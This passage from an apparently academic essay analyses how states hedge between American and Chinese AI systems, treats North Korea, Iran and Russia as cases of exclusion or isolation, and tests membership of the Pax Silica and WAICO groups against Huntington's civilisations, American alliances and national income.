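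South Korea had a lot to lose by choosing a side early. It is the second-largest producer of semiconductors, with more than 60 per cent of the market for memory chips, and Tran reports that over half of its chip exports went to China in 2024. Its two big chipmakers, Samsung and SK Hynix, also own factories in China that need American machinery. When the United States restricted exports of this machinery in 2022, the Korean government negotiated waivers that let both companies keep supplying their Chinese plants without a licence for each shipment. According to Tran, the waivers gave South Korea time to adjust and to plan investments worth billions of dollars before committing to either side.

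The waivers did provide more time, but it is less certain that Korean delay produced them. The United States had its own reasons to grant them, because those factories make a large share of the world's memory chips and closing them would have raised prices for American companies and helped Chinese competitors. Tran argues that Washington feared pushing Seoul towards Beijing, but cites no record of American officials saying so or of Korean officials threatening to move closer to China. Tran also claims to trace how decisions came about, but in the Korean case mostly lists outcomes that are consistent with the theory.

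Its chronology is also wrong at an important point. In mid-2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might revoke the waivers, and Tran says that Seoul "responded with deeper diplomatic and industrial hedging". Tran's first example is South Korea's place among the eighteen favoured allies under the AI Diffusion Rule. But that rule dates from January 2025 and Washington abandoned it in May, so it can't have been a response to the signals. South Korea's AI law, another example, also came before them. Only the country's plan to build its own AI models, with a fund of 100 trillion won (about $70 billion), came at the right time.

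The example of South Korea does not support the paper's larger thesis that states gain leverage because nobody can see inside AI models. The waivers concerned machines in factories whose locations were well known.

Tran acknowledges some of this, writing in the conclusion that the analysis does not depend on deliberate intent and does not offer a full causal theory. That is a large concession for a paper about strategy. A government that delays because its ministries disagree, or because an election is coming, may end up with the same options as one that delays on purpose, but the difference matters a good deal for predicting what it will do next.

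South Korea's response to an American proposal on chips was a better example of deliberate delay. In March 2022, Washington proposed a group of four chip producers made up of the United States, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan. In August, South Korea agreed to attend a preliminary meeting, which committed it to little, and its foreign minister said the group was not meant to exclude China.

Events since then suggest that delay has limits for an ally. Washington revoked the waivers in August 2025, effective at the end of the year, and then granted permission for 2026 only. The factories kept running, but the companies now have to ask again every year. South Korea also helped to found Pax Silica, and Nvidia agreed to supply it with more than 260,000 chips. South Korea used the time to protect its factories in China while its AI industry moved closer to the United States.

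### Whether this is a fourth response

Huntington wrote that states might combine his three forms of response, so a defender could say that he had already allowed for cases like Kazakhstan's. On this view, joining Pax Silica is partial band-wagoning and joining WAICO is partial balancing.

Kazakhstan isn't combining band-wagoning and balancing as Huntington defines them, because it is doing neither. It offers uranium and buys chips without trying to become Western, and as far as anyone can tell, it joined WAICO with no wish to reduce American power. Huntington's defender has a stronger case using the realist meanings of the two terms, which come close to the offsetting policies that Kuik found in Malaysia and Singapore, but the scheme that covers Kazakhstan is then Kuik's rather than Huntington's.

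Huntington's omission of hedging is partly excusable. His three forms are all responses to a single dominant power, the West of 1993, and a state cannot hedge unless it has two powers to choose between. China could not then have supplied Kazakhstan with a language model or founded an international organisation to rival an American one, so states had little to hedge with. The omission became serious as China grew. Hedging is best treated as a fourth response, though many states that look like hedgers are only trading with everybody.

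The table applies the stricter test. Sales to both powers do not count, nor does membership of a club.

| Country | American side of its AI system | Chinese side of its AI system | Both in the same part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Nvidia chips; models built on Meta's weights | A national model built with 01.AI | In models, not in chips |
| Singapore | Nvidia chips; Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres; public models built on Google's weights | A public model built on Alibaba's weights | In models, not in chips |
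| Malaysia | Nvidia chips; American cloud companies | Chinese tenants; a private project with Huawei chips | Briefly announced in chips, then disowned |
| Thailand | Nvidia chips; American cloud companies | Huawei's cloud; TikTok's data hosting | In cloud services |
| Indonesia | Nvidia chips; American cloud companies | Huawei's and Alibaba's clouds | In cloud services |
| Brazil | Nvidia chips; American cloud companies | Huawei's cloud; a planned TikTok data centre | In cloud services |
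| South Korea | Nvidia chips | China is mainly a customer and a site for factories | No |

None of these governments has a working Chinese alternative to Nvidia on a national scale. Chinese and Western cloud providers operate side by side, but that may only mean that the market is open, since Huawei and Amazon would both sell to Thai companies even if the Thai government had no strategy. The table has little evidence that any government pays extra to keep both. Kazakhstan and Singapore come closest, with public money behind models of both Chinese and Western origin, but models are the cheapest part of the system to duplicate.

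### When hedging fails

A simple example shows why a state might delay its choice. Suppose Tarvia, the invented state from the discussion of Walt's theory, is choosing between the AI systems of powers A and B. One will turn out to be worth 10 to Tarvia and the other 2, and Tarvia thinks each is equally likely to be the better one. If it commits now, it can expect 6. If it keeps both for a few years and then chooses the better one, it gets 10 minus 1 for the duplication, or 9.

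The power with the better system might also lose patience and shut Tarvia out. Tarvia would then have the worse system, worth 2, minus the 1 it had already spent, leaving it with 1. If the chance of this is *p*, waiting is worth 9 − 8*p*, which falls below 6 once *p* is greater than three in eight. A demand for exclusivity, such as the draft letter, works by raising *p*. Even an uncertain or unofficial demand can change a cautious government's mind.

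For Kazakhstan, *p* still looks low, because Washington wants its minerals and hasn't sent the letter. It was high for the Emirati company G42 in 2023, when G42 faced a possible American blacklist. American officials had far more evidence of a Chinese connection in that case, and they were deciding about some of the most advanced chips in the world. The demand for exclusivity seems to grow with the value of the technology. If Ekibastuz does receive 100,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, the Americans will probably become much stricter about Kazakhstan's Chinese partners.

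A state that neither power needs can join both groups if they will admit it, perhaps without anyone objecting. But the two powers will not compete for its favour, so it gets only what each offers everyone, such as training courses and models that are free to download. All seven countries in the table have received serious offers because they have minerals, cheap electricity, a good location or a chip industry. Most poor members of WAICO have less to bargain with, so they can easily keep ties to both sides but gain little from doing so.

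Hedging also fails when the second supplier doesn't have enough to sell. Huawei can't meet demand in China, so a government that lost its American chips tomorrow could replace few of them with Huawei's Ascend chips, however good its relations with Beijing. Chinese models are easier to obtain, but Haidar reports that Beijing is considering restrictions on foreign access to some of its best ones. If it goes ahead, states that turned to China because America might cut them off could be cut off by China too.

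## North Korea, Iran and Russia outside the American system

North Korea, Iran and Russia can't hedge in chips, because Washington forbids the sale of advanced chips to all three. The leading American AI companies don't serve them either. Isolation in Huntington's sense is a state's own choice, so this exclusion is not evidence for or against his view that isolation is rare and has serious disadvantages.

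How a government treats technology it could easily get shows whether it is isolating itself or being excluded by others. A government that blocks a free website is isolating itself, while one that pays smugglers for servers wants them. The same government may do both, so its access to chips, models and networks should be assessed separately.

### North Korea

North Korea was one of Huntington's two examples of isolation, and its internet restrictions, which sanctions don't require, still fit his definition. Baek (2025), in *Digital Architecture of Control*, writes that no one in the country has free access to the internet, apart from limited use for specific purposes. About a fifth of North Koreans use a Wi-Fi network connected to a domestic intranet.

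The government treats AI research differently. Kim Il Sung University opened a centre in 2014 for work on voice and text recognition, interpretation and data analysis, according to *North Korea’s Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a report from the think tank 38 North. Another 38 North report, *North Korea’s International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), searched a database of journals for about 800 technical terms and found 161 publications by North Korean researchers from 2017 to 2023, which put the country 145th in the world. Their co-authors came from at least 12 countries, and about 70 of the papers involved China.

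The United Nations had banned scientific and technical cooperation with North Korea in November 2016. Some of the papers may have come from projects that began before the ban, such as a 2017 paper on controlling the motors in industrial robots, whose authors included researchers at Chinese and American universities. The number of papers is a poor measure of North Korea's ability because it leaves out the country's own journals and includes some work that is barely about AI. It is better evidence of what the government wants, since a state trying to keep out foreign science would be unlikely to let its researchers publish with 45 foreign institutions.

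Russia has become another partner. In 2025 the director of the university's AI institute said that it was sending students and researchers to Russia and other countries, and that sanctions remained a major barrier (The Moscow Times, *North Korea Seeks AI Collaboration With Russia*, 2025). He was speaking to a pro-Pyongyang outlet and had a motive to blame sanctions, but he would not have complained about a barrier his government wanted. In October 2026 the two countries' education chiefs agreed to more AI exchanges (Sokolin, *North Korean, Russian education chiefs agree to boost exchanges in AI*, 2026).

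Evidence about hardware is much thinner. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* warns that any estimate of the country's present AI capabilities would be "extremely speculative". Independent evidence has probably become scarcer since March 2024, when Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions. NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI* quotes a defector who trained as a programmer in Pyongyang and thinks the country has the talent but lacks foreign currency, internet access and powerful hardware.

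In October 2026 North Korea exhibited its first known chatbot, Fountain of Wisdom. Kim Il Sung University and a Pyongyang software company built it to answer questions about science and technology in Korean or English. A filter appears to screen each question before the model receives it. 38 North thinks the underlying model is probably an open-weight one from an American or Chinese laboratory, such as Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen (*North Korea shows off AI chatbot at IT exhibition*, Reuters report carried by Dunya News, 2026). It inferred this from television footage. Nobody outside the country is known to have tested the chatbot, and its builders have not disclosed what hardware it runs on.

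In Radio Free Asia's *North Korea unveils AI chatbot, but puts ideological control before innovation* (2026), Kim Min-jung, of a research institute tied to South Korea's intelligence service, explained that chip sanctions would not prevent this because another company has already done the expensive training, and adapting the result to Korean takes only a few older chips. She also pointed to a June 2026 paper in which North Korean scientists built a small version of OpenAI's old GPT-2 design to recognise handwriting. The paper shows that they study foreign methods, but not that they downloaded OpenAI's weights or used them in the chatbot.

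The state also earns money on the foreign networks it keeps from its people. Google linked suspected North Korean hackers to break-ins at cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe, in which they used AI to deceive victims and exploited coding assistants to spread malware (Reddy, 2026, *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware*). Investigators also believe that North Koreans used AI in the October 2026 theft from the exchange Binance (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *North Korea Deploys Its Own AI Chatbot*). *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (The Record, 2026) puts the loss at about $6.3 billion, roughly a fifth of North Korea's annual output on South Korean estimates.

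These attributions come from American companies and agencies, which have an interest in the matter but also see the attacks most closely. If the attributions are right, full isolation would deprive the regime of one of its main sources of foreign currency.

Some North Koreans have used American chatbots too. Jung (2025) reports in *North Korea shows signs of ramping up ChatGPT use* that OpenAI banned accounts from the country in February 2025, shortly before state propaganda showed scholars in Pyongyang learning about ChatGPT. The government therefore isolates its population while giving chosen scientists and hackers access to foreign AI.

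### Iran

Iran has spent more than a decade building the National Information Network, a domestic internet that can keep banks, government sites and Iranian apps running when the state cuts foreign connections. According to *The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran* (Amjadi, 2026), the government cut most people off for 88 days in 2026, during the war with the United States, then began to restore access gradually. Even in normal times, the government blocks many foreign sites, though some officials and journalists have SIM cards that bypass the filters.

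Novak (2026) argues in *Iran Regime's Internet Restrictions Threaten Universities, Scientific Progress, and Young People's Future* that the restrictions have damaged university teaching and research. The article appeared in an opposition outlet that has good reason to stress the harm. Still, it is hard to see how researchers could keep up with AI during months without access to foreign papers and software.

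In 2021 Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, called for the country to be among the world's top ten in AI. He told the cabinet in 2024 that merely using AI was not enough, and that the West might one day create a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency and make others ask permission to use the technology. In March 2025 the government presented a prototype of a national AI platform, which researchers at Sharif University of Technology had built with open-source tools. Officials said it would keep working if Iran lost its connection to the internet.

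Much less is known about the computers available to run it. The Simorgh supercomputer reached 0.56 petaflops when Iran unveiled it in 2021, about what ten Nvidia H100s can do in the same kind of arithmetic. Iran may have smuggled in many better chips since then, but nobody has published a reliable count. American sanctions forbid the sale of advanced chips and restrict cloud services. They have also led OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to exclude Iranian users, so a student in Tehran may have to get past both the government's filter and OpenAI's block to use ChatGPT. Many do so with virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise a user's location.

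The Iranian state also uses foreign AI. In January 2025 Google reported that Iranian groups were the heaviest users of its Gemini chatbot among the state-backed hackers it tracked. The Washington Institute's *Iran and the AI Threats We Cannot See* (2026) argues that Iran and its proxies also use open-weight models for warfare, repression and propaganda. The institute is an American policy organisation with firm views on Iran. Its claim is plausible but hard to check, because developers usually can't see who runs copies of their models.

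Iran has turned diplomatically to China and its partners, though this has not visibly brought it any chips. It joined WAICO in July 2026 and is named in a declaration on AI cooperation by the leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic group that includes China and Russia. The text appears in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. India, also a member, is missing from the list of leaders.

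### Russia

Unlike North Korea and Iran, Russia had ordinary access to Western AI hardware until it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The United States and its allies then restricted chip exports, and Nvidia stopped its shipments. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, stopped making the processors that Russian companies had designed. Amazon's cloud business stopped accepting new Russian customers, and Microsoft suspended new sales. In 2024, American and European sanctions on business software led Microsoft to withdraw cloud products from many of its existing Russian clients.

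The main Russian AI supercomputers therefore date from 2021 or earlier and use chips older than the H100. Reuters reported in November 2026 that Russia makes no advanced chips of its own and cannot catch up with the United States and China. President Vladimir Putin acknowledged at a Moscow conference that the industry had problems, including a shortage of electricity. The Reuters report, which the Belarusian opposition site Charter97 translated into Russian, was about Kazakhstan's growing cooperation with Russia on AI. That cooperation will not make American officials more willing to grant licences for the data centre at Ekibastuz.

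Russia has tried hard to get around the restrictions. In 2022 it legalised "parallel imports", goods that enter the country without the manufacturer's consent. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 advanced Dell servers to Russia in five months. Such a server holds eight AI chips, so the shipments could have contained nearly 9,000. These imports now seem to be shrinking. CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026) reports a steep fall, based on figures from Kodik, which has a commercial interest in the subject.

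Smuggling in servers is inconsistent with isolation, but Russia has also restricted some foreign technology by choice. Its rules favour domestic hardware in state bodies and critical infrastructure. A government working group has proposed temporarily allowing foreign AI chips there, subject to security requirements, because Russia lacks enough domestic capacity, according to RB.RU's *Российским разработчикам могут разрешить использовать иностранные чипы для ИИ*. If the government agrees, it will have relaxed one of its own restrictions because it left Russia with too little compute.

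Russia is stronger in AI models than in chips. The state-controlled bank Sber has GigaChat and the internet company Yandex has YandexGPT, and both work well in Russian. But Yandex built one version of YandexGPT starting from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen. Other Russian businesses are rapidly adopting Chinese models because they are cheaper and can run on Russian computers, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026), which cites the newspaper Kommersant.

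A new Russian law puts domestic models under state control, and Moscow hopes to sell this "sovereign AI" abroad, according to the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (2026). The Atlantic Council is an American think tank critical of the Kremlin, but it is reasonable to ask how sovereign a Russian product is if it is built on Chinese weights and runs on old American chips.

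### The chip trade between Russia and China

American officials estimated that about 90 per cent of Russia's imported microelectronics came from China in 2023. They had a reason to emphasise the figure, because they were pressing Beijing to stop the supply. The figure also includes Western chips that reached Russia through Chinese and Hong Kong traders, and most of the total is ordinary components for cars, appliances and weapons rather than AI chips.

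Russia has barely begun to replace Nvidia's AI chips with Chinese ones. Vedomosti's *ПАКи с китайскими GPU могут выйти на российский рынок в 2027 году* (2026) reports that systems with Chinese AI chips may reach the Russian market in 2027, but that people in the industry don't yet expect Chinese chips to replace Nvidia's on a large scale. Russian companies are interested, though. CNews' *Россия ищет замену Nvidia* (2026) compares the Chinese alternatives and describes Russian companies as suffering a real "microchip famine".

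Ahmed (2026) argues in *While the U.S. flip-flops on chip sanctions* that American controls are creating the conditions for a Sino-Russian chip alliance. The evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim. Russia has no other supplier to turn to, and China would like customers for its chips. But Huawei has no chips to spare, and a Chinese supplier that sells openly to Russia risks American sanctions on itself and its bank. An alliance on those terms will not reduce American power much.

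Russia was also a founding member of WAICO. It sent Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy chief of staff to Putin, to sign the agreement, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Russia's membership fits balancing better than Brazil's does, because Russia openly opposes the United States in other fields.

### Whether any of them rejects AI

| Country | What the government itself keeps out | What sanctions and foreign companies keep out | Foreign AI still in use, and the route |
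|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | The global internet, for almost everyone | Advanced chips, most research cooperation, American chatbots | Probably an American or Chinese open-weight model, by download; American services, through accounts that evade the companies' bans |
| Iran | Many foreign sites, and nearly all foreign traffic for 88 days in 2026 | Advanced chips, many cloud services, American chatbots | American chatbots, through VPNs; reportedly open-weight models, by download |
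| Russia | Western social networks; some foreign hardware in the state sector | New Nvidia chips, many cloud services, American chatbots | Chinese models, by download and inside Russian products; Nvidia servers, through traders in third countries |

None of the three governments rejects AI as a Western influence. Iran comes closest in its public statements. In September 2026 it warned that AI could produce an "invisible dictatorship", according to state-owned Press TV's *Iran warns AI could become apparatus of ‘invisible dictatorship’* (2026). But Iran also wants AI for itself, and its warning came with complaints about how other countries use AI in war. Putin complained in 2023 that some Western models ignored or even "cancelled" Russian culture. He concluded that Russia needed better models of its own and said that banning AI was impossible.

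North Korea's leader is more enthusiastic than either. Kim Jong Un toured munitions factories in September 2026 and called for them to modernise with AI and automation (Reddy, *Kim Jong Un inspects weapons factories, calls for AI and automation upgrades*, 2026). A month later, South Korea's intelligence service told lawmakers that Pyongyang had created a body to direct military AI (Financial News, *국정원 "北, 국방 AI 기술 육성 총괄조직 신설"*, 2026). The service is Pyongyang's adversary and has sometimes been wrong about the North, but this claim is consistent with Kim's public statements.

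Huntington was right that isolation is rare, since even North Korea, his own example, now isolates only its population. His explanation for isolation, fear of corruption by the West, fits less well. A 2020 North Korean law punishes people who watch, listen to or distribute foreign films and music, but its main target is entertainment from South Korea, which Huntington placed in the same Confucian civilisation as the North. Pyongyang seems to fear that its citizens will learn how much better South Koreans live, and a chatbot could give them that information.

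### Why isolation has become more expensive

Japan's seclusion cost it little at first, because the weapons and machines of its potential enemies changed slowly. The cost rose sharply once Europe and America industrialised. Suppose a technology improves by 3 per cent a year. A country that cuts itself off for six years ends up with equipment about 16 per cent worse than its rivals'. If the technology doubles in power every year, the rivals are 64 times ahead after the same six years. (Being 64 times more powerful doesn't make a system 64 times more useful, so the example exaggerates the practical loss.)

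The range of uses matters as much as the speed. North Korean researchers have applied AI to textiles, robotics, telecommunications, medical studies and remote sensing, among other fields, so banning it to avoid political trouble would mean giving up something in every one of these fields. North Korea's enemies would also keep improving their weapons.

Isolation hurts some countries more than others. A country with few data centres and unreliable electricity cannot make much use of the best models, so it loses less by going without them than Russia would. North Korea is poor partly because of its earlier isolation, and that poverty leaves it with less to lose from further isolation.

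### The value of political control

The government of a closed state might accept even very large losses to stay in power. North Korea's has done so before, keeping its political system closed through a famine in the 1990s that killed hundreds of thousands of people. The prospect of lost growth is therefore weak evidence that such a government would give up isolation, and Iran's blackout suggests that North Korea's is not the only government of this kind.

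But AI can increase a regime's control, so wanting control is not a reason to reject it. *AI for Individual Rights*, a newsletter from the Human Rights Foundation, discusses a report that North Korea may have developed AI for dangerous kinds of surveillance despite lacking advanced chips. The foundation campaigns against dictatorships and the evidence is uncertain, but the regime's incentive is obvious. Ordinary North Koreans suffer most from a poor economy, while the regime itself would suffer if its weapons, police or hackers fell behind. It would probably give its military, police and hackers the best AI it can get and restrict everyone else's access.

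A downloaded model also lets a government adopt technology with less outside contact than the internet brings, because the model works offline and officials can inspect it first. An internet connection keeps bringing in whatever foreigners publish next. Radio Free Asia quotes Kim Min-jung as saying that Pyongyang wants to "channel residents’ curiosity into a government-controlled outlet" before they look for foreign media.

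The separation is imperfect, because a model trained on foreign text may reproduce ideas from it. Fountain of Wisdom's makers evidently worry about this. In addition to the filter, they added an on-screen notice that forbids political and "uncultured" questions and makes the user alone responsible for misuse. People who fear punishment will ask a chatbot fewer questions, even about chemistry, so the regime gives up some of the benefit to keep control. The loss depends largely on how many people are allowed to use the system, a number the regime has not disclosed.

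## Whether the two groups follow Huntington's civilisations

North Korea, Iran and Russia had little choice about American chips, so they are poor evidence on whether culture decides which side a state takes. The memberships of Pax Silica and WAICO are a wider test. If Huntington's 1993 ranking is a good guide, Western and Latin American states should have joined Pax Silica, the American group, and Orthodox, Muslim, Confucian, Hindu and Buddhist states should have joined WAICO, the Chinese one. They broadly did, but a list of American treaty allies, or of rich countries, predicts membership at least as well.

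### The two lists

Neither membership list is fully clear. Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg told IANS on 26 June 2026 that Pax Silica had 24 members, and ITIF counted 25 in August, after Italy had signed. Announcements up to the end of July name 26 states, not counting the European Union, so one of the states listed below may not be a member. Canada, Taiwan and Estonia are observers.

WAICO still had 38 founding members on 9 November, according to Xinhua. No full list seems to be public. Besides China, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and AsiaOne named ten of the 29 states that signed on 16 July. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) adds Ethiopia and Cameroon, the Lesotho Tribune adds Lesotho, and Cambodia, Malaysia and Myanmar also signed that day. Fudan University lists eight states that signed on 30 and 31 July.

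That makes 25 named members and leaves 13 unnamed. AsiaOne counts ten African and twelve Asian states among the first 29 signatories, so at least seven of the unnamed members are African and four or five are Asian.

### The count by civilisation

The table assigns United Nations members to civilisations, following the map in Huntington's 1996 book as closely as possible. Percentages are shares of each civilisation's states. Kazakhstan, the only state in both groups, appears in both columns.

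| Civilisation (UN members) | In Pax Silica, end of July 2026 | Known to be in WAICO, mid-August 2026 | Not known to be in either |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Western (36) | 11 (31%): Australia, Britain, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Norway, Philippines, Portugal, Sweden, United States | None | 25 (69%) |
| Latin American (19) | 6 (32%): Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama, Paraguay | 3 (16%): Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela | 10 (53%) |
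| Islamic (44) | 3 (7%): Kazakhstan, Qatar, United Arab Emirates | 7 (16%): Brunei, Indonesia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sudan | 35 (80%) |
| African (36) | None | 4 (11%): Cameroon, Lesotho, Tanzania, Togo | 32 (89%) |
| Orthodox (13) | 1 (8%): Greece | 4 (31%): Belarus, Georgia, Russia, Serbia | 8 (62%) |
| Buddhist (7) | None | 3 (43%): Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar | 4 (57%) |
| Sinic (5) | 2 (40%): Singapore, South Korea | 2 (40%): China, Vietnam | 1 (20%) |
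| Hindu (2) | 1 (50%): India | None | 1 (50%) |
| Japanese (1) | 1 (100%): Japan | None | None |
| No clear place (30) | 1 (3%): Israel | 2 (7%): Dominica, Ethiopia | 27 (90%) |

The last column adds up to 143 states, including the 13 unnamed WAICO members. Subtracting them leaves 130 of the UN's 193 members, about two-thirds, in neither group. Most of those 13 must come from the African and Islamic rows, so the true WAICO shares there are higher than the table shows.

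Several countries' assignments are doubtful. Huntington's map shows most of the Philippines as Western. He classed Greece as Orthodox and called it an outsider in Western organisations, though it has been in NATO since 1952. Kazakhstan could be classed as Orthodox rather than Islamic, given its Russian minority. He described Ethiopia as a "lone country" without cultural relatives, and he never settled where Israel or the English-speaking Caribbean belonged. He listed Sudan, Tanzania and Malaysia as divided between civilisations. The totals for the African and Islamic civilisations are approximate because the border between them runs through several West African states.

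A bigger problem is how to count the European Union. The European Commission signed Pax Silica on behalf of the whole EU, but only seven of the 27 members have also signed individually. If the Commission's signature counts for all of them, Pax Silica has 46 states, including 28 of the 36 Western ones, and the West looks much more united. Germany and Greece evidently thought it worth signing separately on the same day, which is a reason not to count France, the loudest sceptic, as a member on the basis of the Commission's signature.

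The table partly supports Huntington. WAICO has no known Western member, and Pax Silica has no African or Buddhist one. Muslim countries are the largest bloc among WAICO's known members, which looks a little like the Confucian-Islamic connection Huntington described in 1993.

The states in the Sinic row fit Huntington's prediction much less well. He expected states to gather around the leading power of their own civilisation, but China has attracted only Vietnam. South Korea and Singapore helped to found the American group, and Taiwan attends it as an observer. Latin America is also divided, despite largely shared history, religion and languages. All six Latin American members of Pax Silica had right-wing presidents when they signed, several of whom admired Donald Trump. Brazil and Cuba, both governed by the left, signed with China, as did Venezuela. The Latin American split may not last,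 because elections can change a country's government.

### Alliances and income sort the members better

Culture helps explain which group a state joined only if it predicts the choice better than simpler explanations do. A fair comparison leaves out the United States and China, which lead the two groups, and Kazakhstan, which joined both. It also leaves out Israel, Dominica and Ethiopia, which Huntington's map does not clearly assign to a civilisation. Of the remaining 44 states, which each joined only one group, 23 joined Pax Silica, so guessing Pax Silica every time would be right for 23 of the 44.

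| Rule: a state joins Pax Silica rather than WAICO if it ... | Correct, out of 44 | Mistakes |
|---|---:|---|
| is Western, Latin American or Japanese | 35 | Brazil, Cuba, Greece, India, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, United Arab Emirates, Venezuela |
| has a defence treaty with the United States, counting the Rio Treaty of 1947 | 39 | Brazil, India, Qatar, Singapore, United Arab Emirates |
| has a defence treaty with the United States, not counting the Rio Treaty | 34 | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, India, Panama, Paraguay, Qatar, Singapore, United Arab Emirates |
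| had a high income in the World Bank's 2025 classification | 37 | Argentina, Brunei, El Salvador, India, Paraguay, Philippines, Russia |

The alliance rule is most accurate when it includes the Rio Treaty, which commits the United States and much of Latin America to defend one another. Venezuela's membership is disputed, and it is counted here as a non-member. The civilisation rule makes every mistake that this version of the alliance rule makes, and gets four more states wrong: Greece, South Korea, Cuba and Venezuela.

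But the Rio Treaty has had almost no practical force for decades, and it is unlikely to be why Paraguay signed a declaration about chips. Without that treaty, the alliance rule sorts slightly fewer states correctly than civilisation does. If the EU's signature counts for all its members, the order changes again. Of the 64 states to sort, income then gets 57 right, alliances (with the Rio Treaty) 55 and civilisation 52.

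These gaps amount to a handful of states, and a single change of government could close some of them. The three explanations also overlap, since most rich countries are Western and most Western countries are American allies. Identifying the 13 unnamed members of WAICO would not help much to separate the explanations, because a poor African state without an American alliance fits all three. Of the three, American alliances best predict the states' own signatures, but only narrowly.

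Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, three of the states that the alliance rule misses, host American forces without a defence treaty. A looser rule that included them would score 42, or 41 if it also had to include Cuba because of Guantánamo Bay. But anyone can improve a rule by adjusting it after seeing the answers. Huntington's defenders might likewise want to move South Korea into the West.

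### Disputes with China and the supply of minerals

Walt's theory predicts that states with a territorial dispute with China will lean towards Washington. Six states on the two lists have a clear dispute. India, Japan and the Philippines joined Pax Silica, while Brunei, Malaysia and Vietnam joined WAICO, so a dispute with China does not by itself predict which group a state joined.

Vietnam is the hardest case for Walt to explain, because it fought China on land in 1979 and at sea in 1988. It may not have meant much by signing. Pakistan and Laos each sent a deputy prime minister to Shanghai, while Vietnam's signatory, according to Fudan University's account, was the acting head of its embassy. But that may only reflect who was available.

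The severity of a state's dispute with China may matter more than its existence. Chinese ships have rammed Philippine boats and fired water cannon at them in recent years, and the 2020 border clash with India was deadly. Malaysia and Brunei have had much quieter disputes. Walt can explain the division this way, but to predict it he would have had to state in advance how severe a dispute must be to put a state in one group rather than the other.

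A leading role in the chip industry predicts membership well. Apart from China, the main makers of advanced chips and chipmaking machines are the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, all of which are members or observers of Pax Silica. Mineral wealth is a much weaker predictor. Voronoi's *The AI Cold War* points out that Chile, with its copper and lithium, is in the American group, while Indonesia, the dominant source of nickel, is in the Chinese one. Paraguay and El Salvador joined despite having no important role in chips or minerals.

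### How little a signature costs

The two groups' lists of signatories mostly show which states had an official at a signing ceremony. Pax Silica's declaration is non-binding. WAICO rests on a treaty, but signing it does not bind a state that still has to ratify it, and no state ratified it before China did in November.

Two states can sign the same agreement without being aligned. Georgia signed it two weeks after Russia, even though Russian troops occupy about a fifth of Georgia's territory and the two countries have had no diplomatic relations since their 2008 war. Huntington could point out that both are Orthodox, but their hostility makes solidarity an unlikely explanation.

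Some states had practical reasons to sign. Helberg told IANS that Panama would receive a $50 million aid package for an AI logistics platform. Xi Jinping pledged 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review. That is about 27 places a year for each of the 37 WAICO members other than China, if only they receive any. This would hardly change the policy of Brazil or Indonesia, but it could be welcome in Lesotho, which has about two million people. Such offers attract poor countries whatever their civilisation, which may be why income predicts membership so well.

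Washington chooses whom to invite to Pax Silica, mostly for their capabilities, while China says that any willing government may join WAICO. Pax Silica's membership therefore partly reflects American preferences, and a state may be missing from it because it was never invited. Huntington did say that a country could band-wagon only if the West accepted it, but the United States accepted Qatar for its money and energy and did not ask it to become Western.

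Singapore's government has explicitly rejected this kind of comparison. Its digital development minister was asked about the two groups in parliament in September, and she confirmed that Singapore had been invited to join WAICO and was considering it, according to her department (MDDI, 2026). She said it was "less meaningful to make one-to-one comparisons between individual initiatives" and that Singapore's overall relationship with each partner matters more. A small state between two large ones has an obvious incentive to say this, but she is probably right. If Singapore accepts, the Sinic row will fit Huntington's prediction better, even though Singapore's culture will not have changed.

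Decisions that require a state to give something up would be better evidence of its alignment than a signature. Examples would be paying WAICO's dues and buying Huawei's chips when Nvidia's were available, or dropping a Chinese supplier without getting American chips in return.

### Earlier tests of the civilisation thesis

Political scientists have tested Huntington's ideas on much larger datasets, though mostly on war rather than membership of organisations. In *Clash of Civilizations, or Realism and Liberalism Déjà Vu?*, Russett, Oneal and Cox (2000) used pairs of states from 1950 to 1992 to test whether two states from different civilisations were more likely to threaten or use force against each other than two from the same one. They controlled for factors that are important in other theories, including distance, relative power, alliances, democracy and trade.

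They found that pairs of states from different civilisations were no more likely to clash than other pairs. The West was the only civilisation within which conflict was significantly rarer. Disputes between civilisations also became less common as the Cold War waned, when Huntington would have expected more of them. But they found that civilisation helped to predict who allied with whom. This complicates the comparison above, because a country's culture may have influenced whether it became an American ally. Portugal's membership of NATO, for example, is related to its being a Western country. South Korea's alliance with the United States is a better test, since it came out of a war in which Americans fought beside one Sinic state against two others.

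Huntington replied in a short piece, *Try Again* (2000). His main objection was that nearly all the data came from the Cold War, while his thesis was about the world after it. The objection is reasonable, and there was not enough evidence at the time to answer it fully.

Henderson and Tucker (2001), in *Clear and Present Strangers*, went back further and divided the record of wars between states into three periods. From 1816 to 1945, states of the same civilisation were more likely to fight each other than states of different ones, the opposite of what Huntington's thesis implies. They found no significant relationship from 1946 to 1988, which is consistent with Huntington's view that the Cold War suppressed cultural conflict. They found none from 1989 to 1992 either. This last period matters most, but it lasted four years and contained very few wars, so the result is weak. Chiozza (2002)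 extended the data to 1997 and also found that states from different civilisations were not more prone to conflict.

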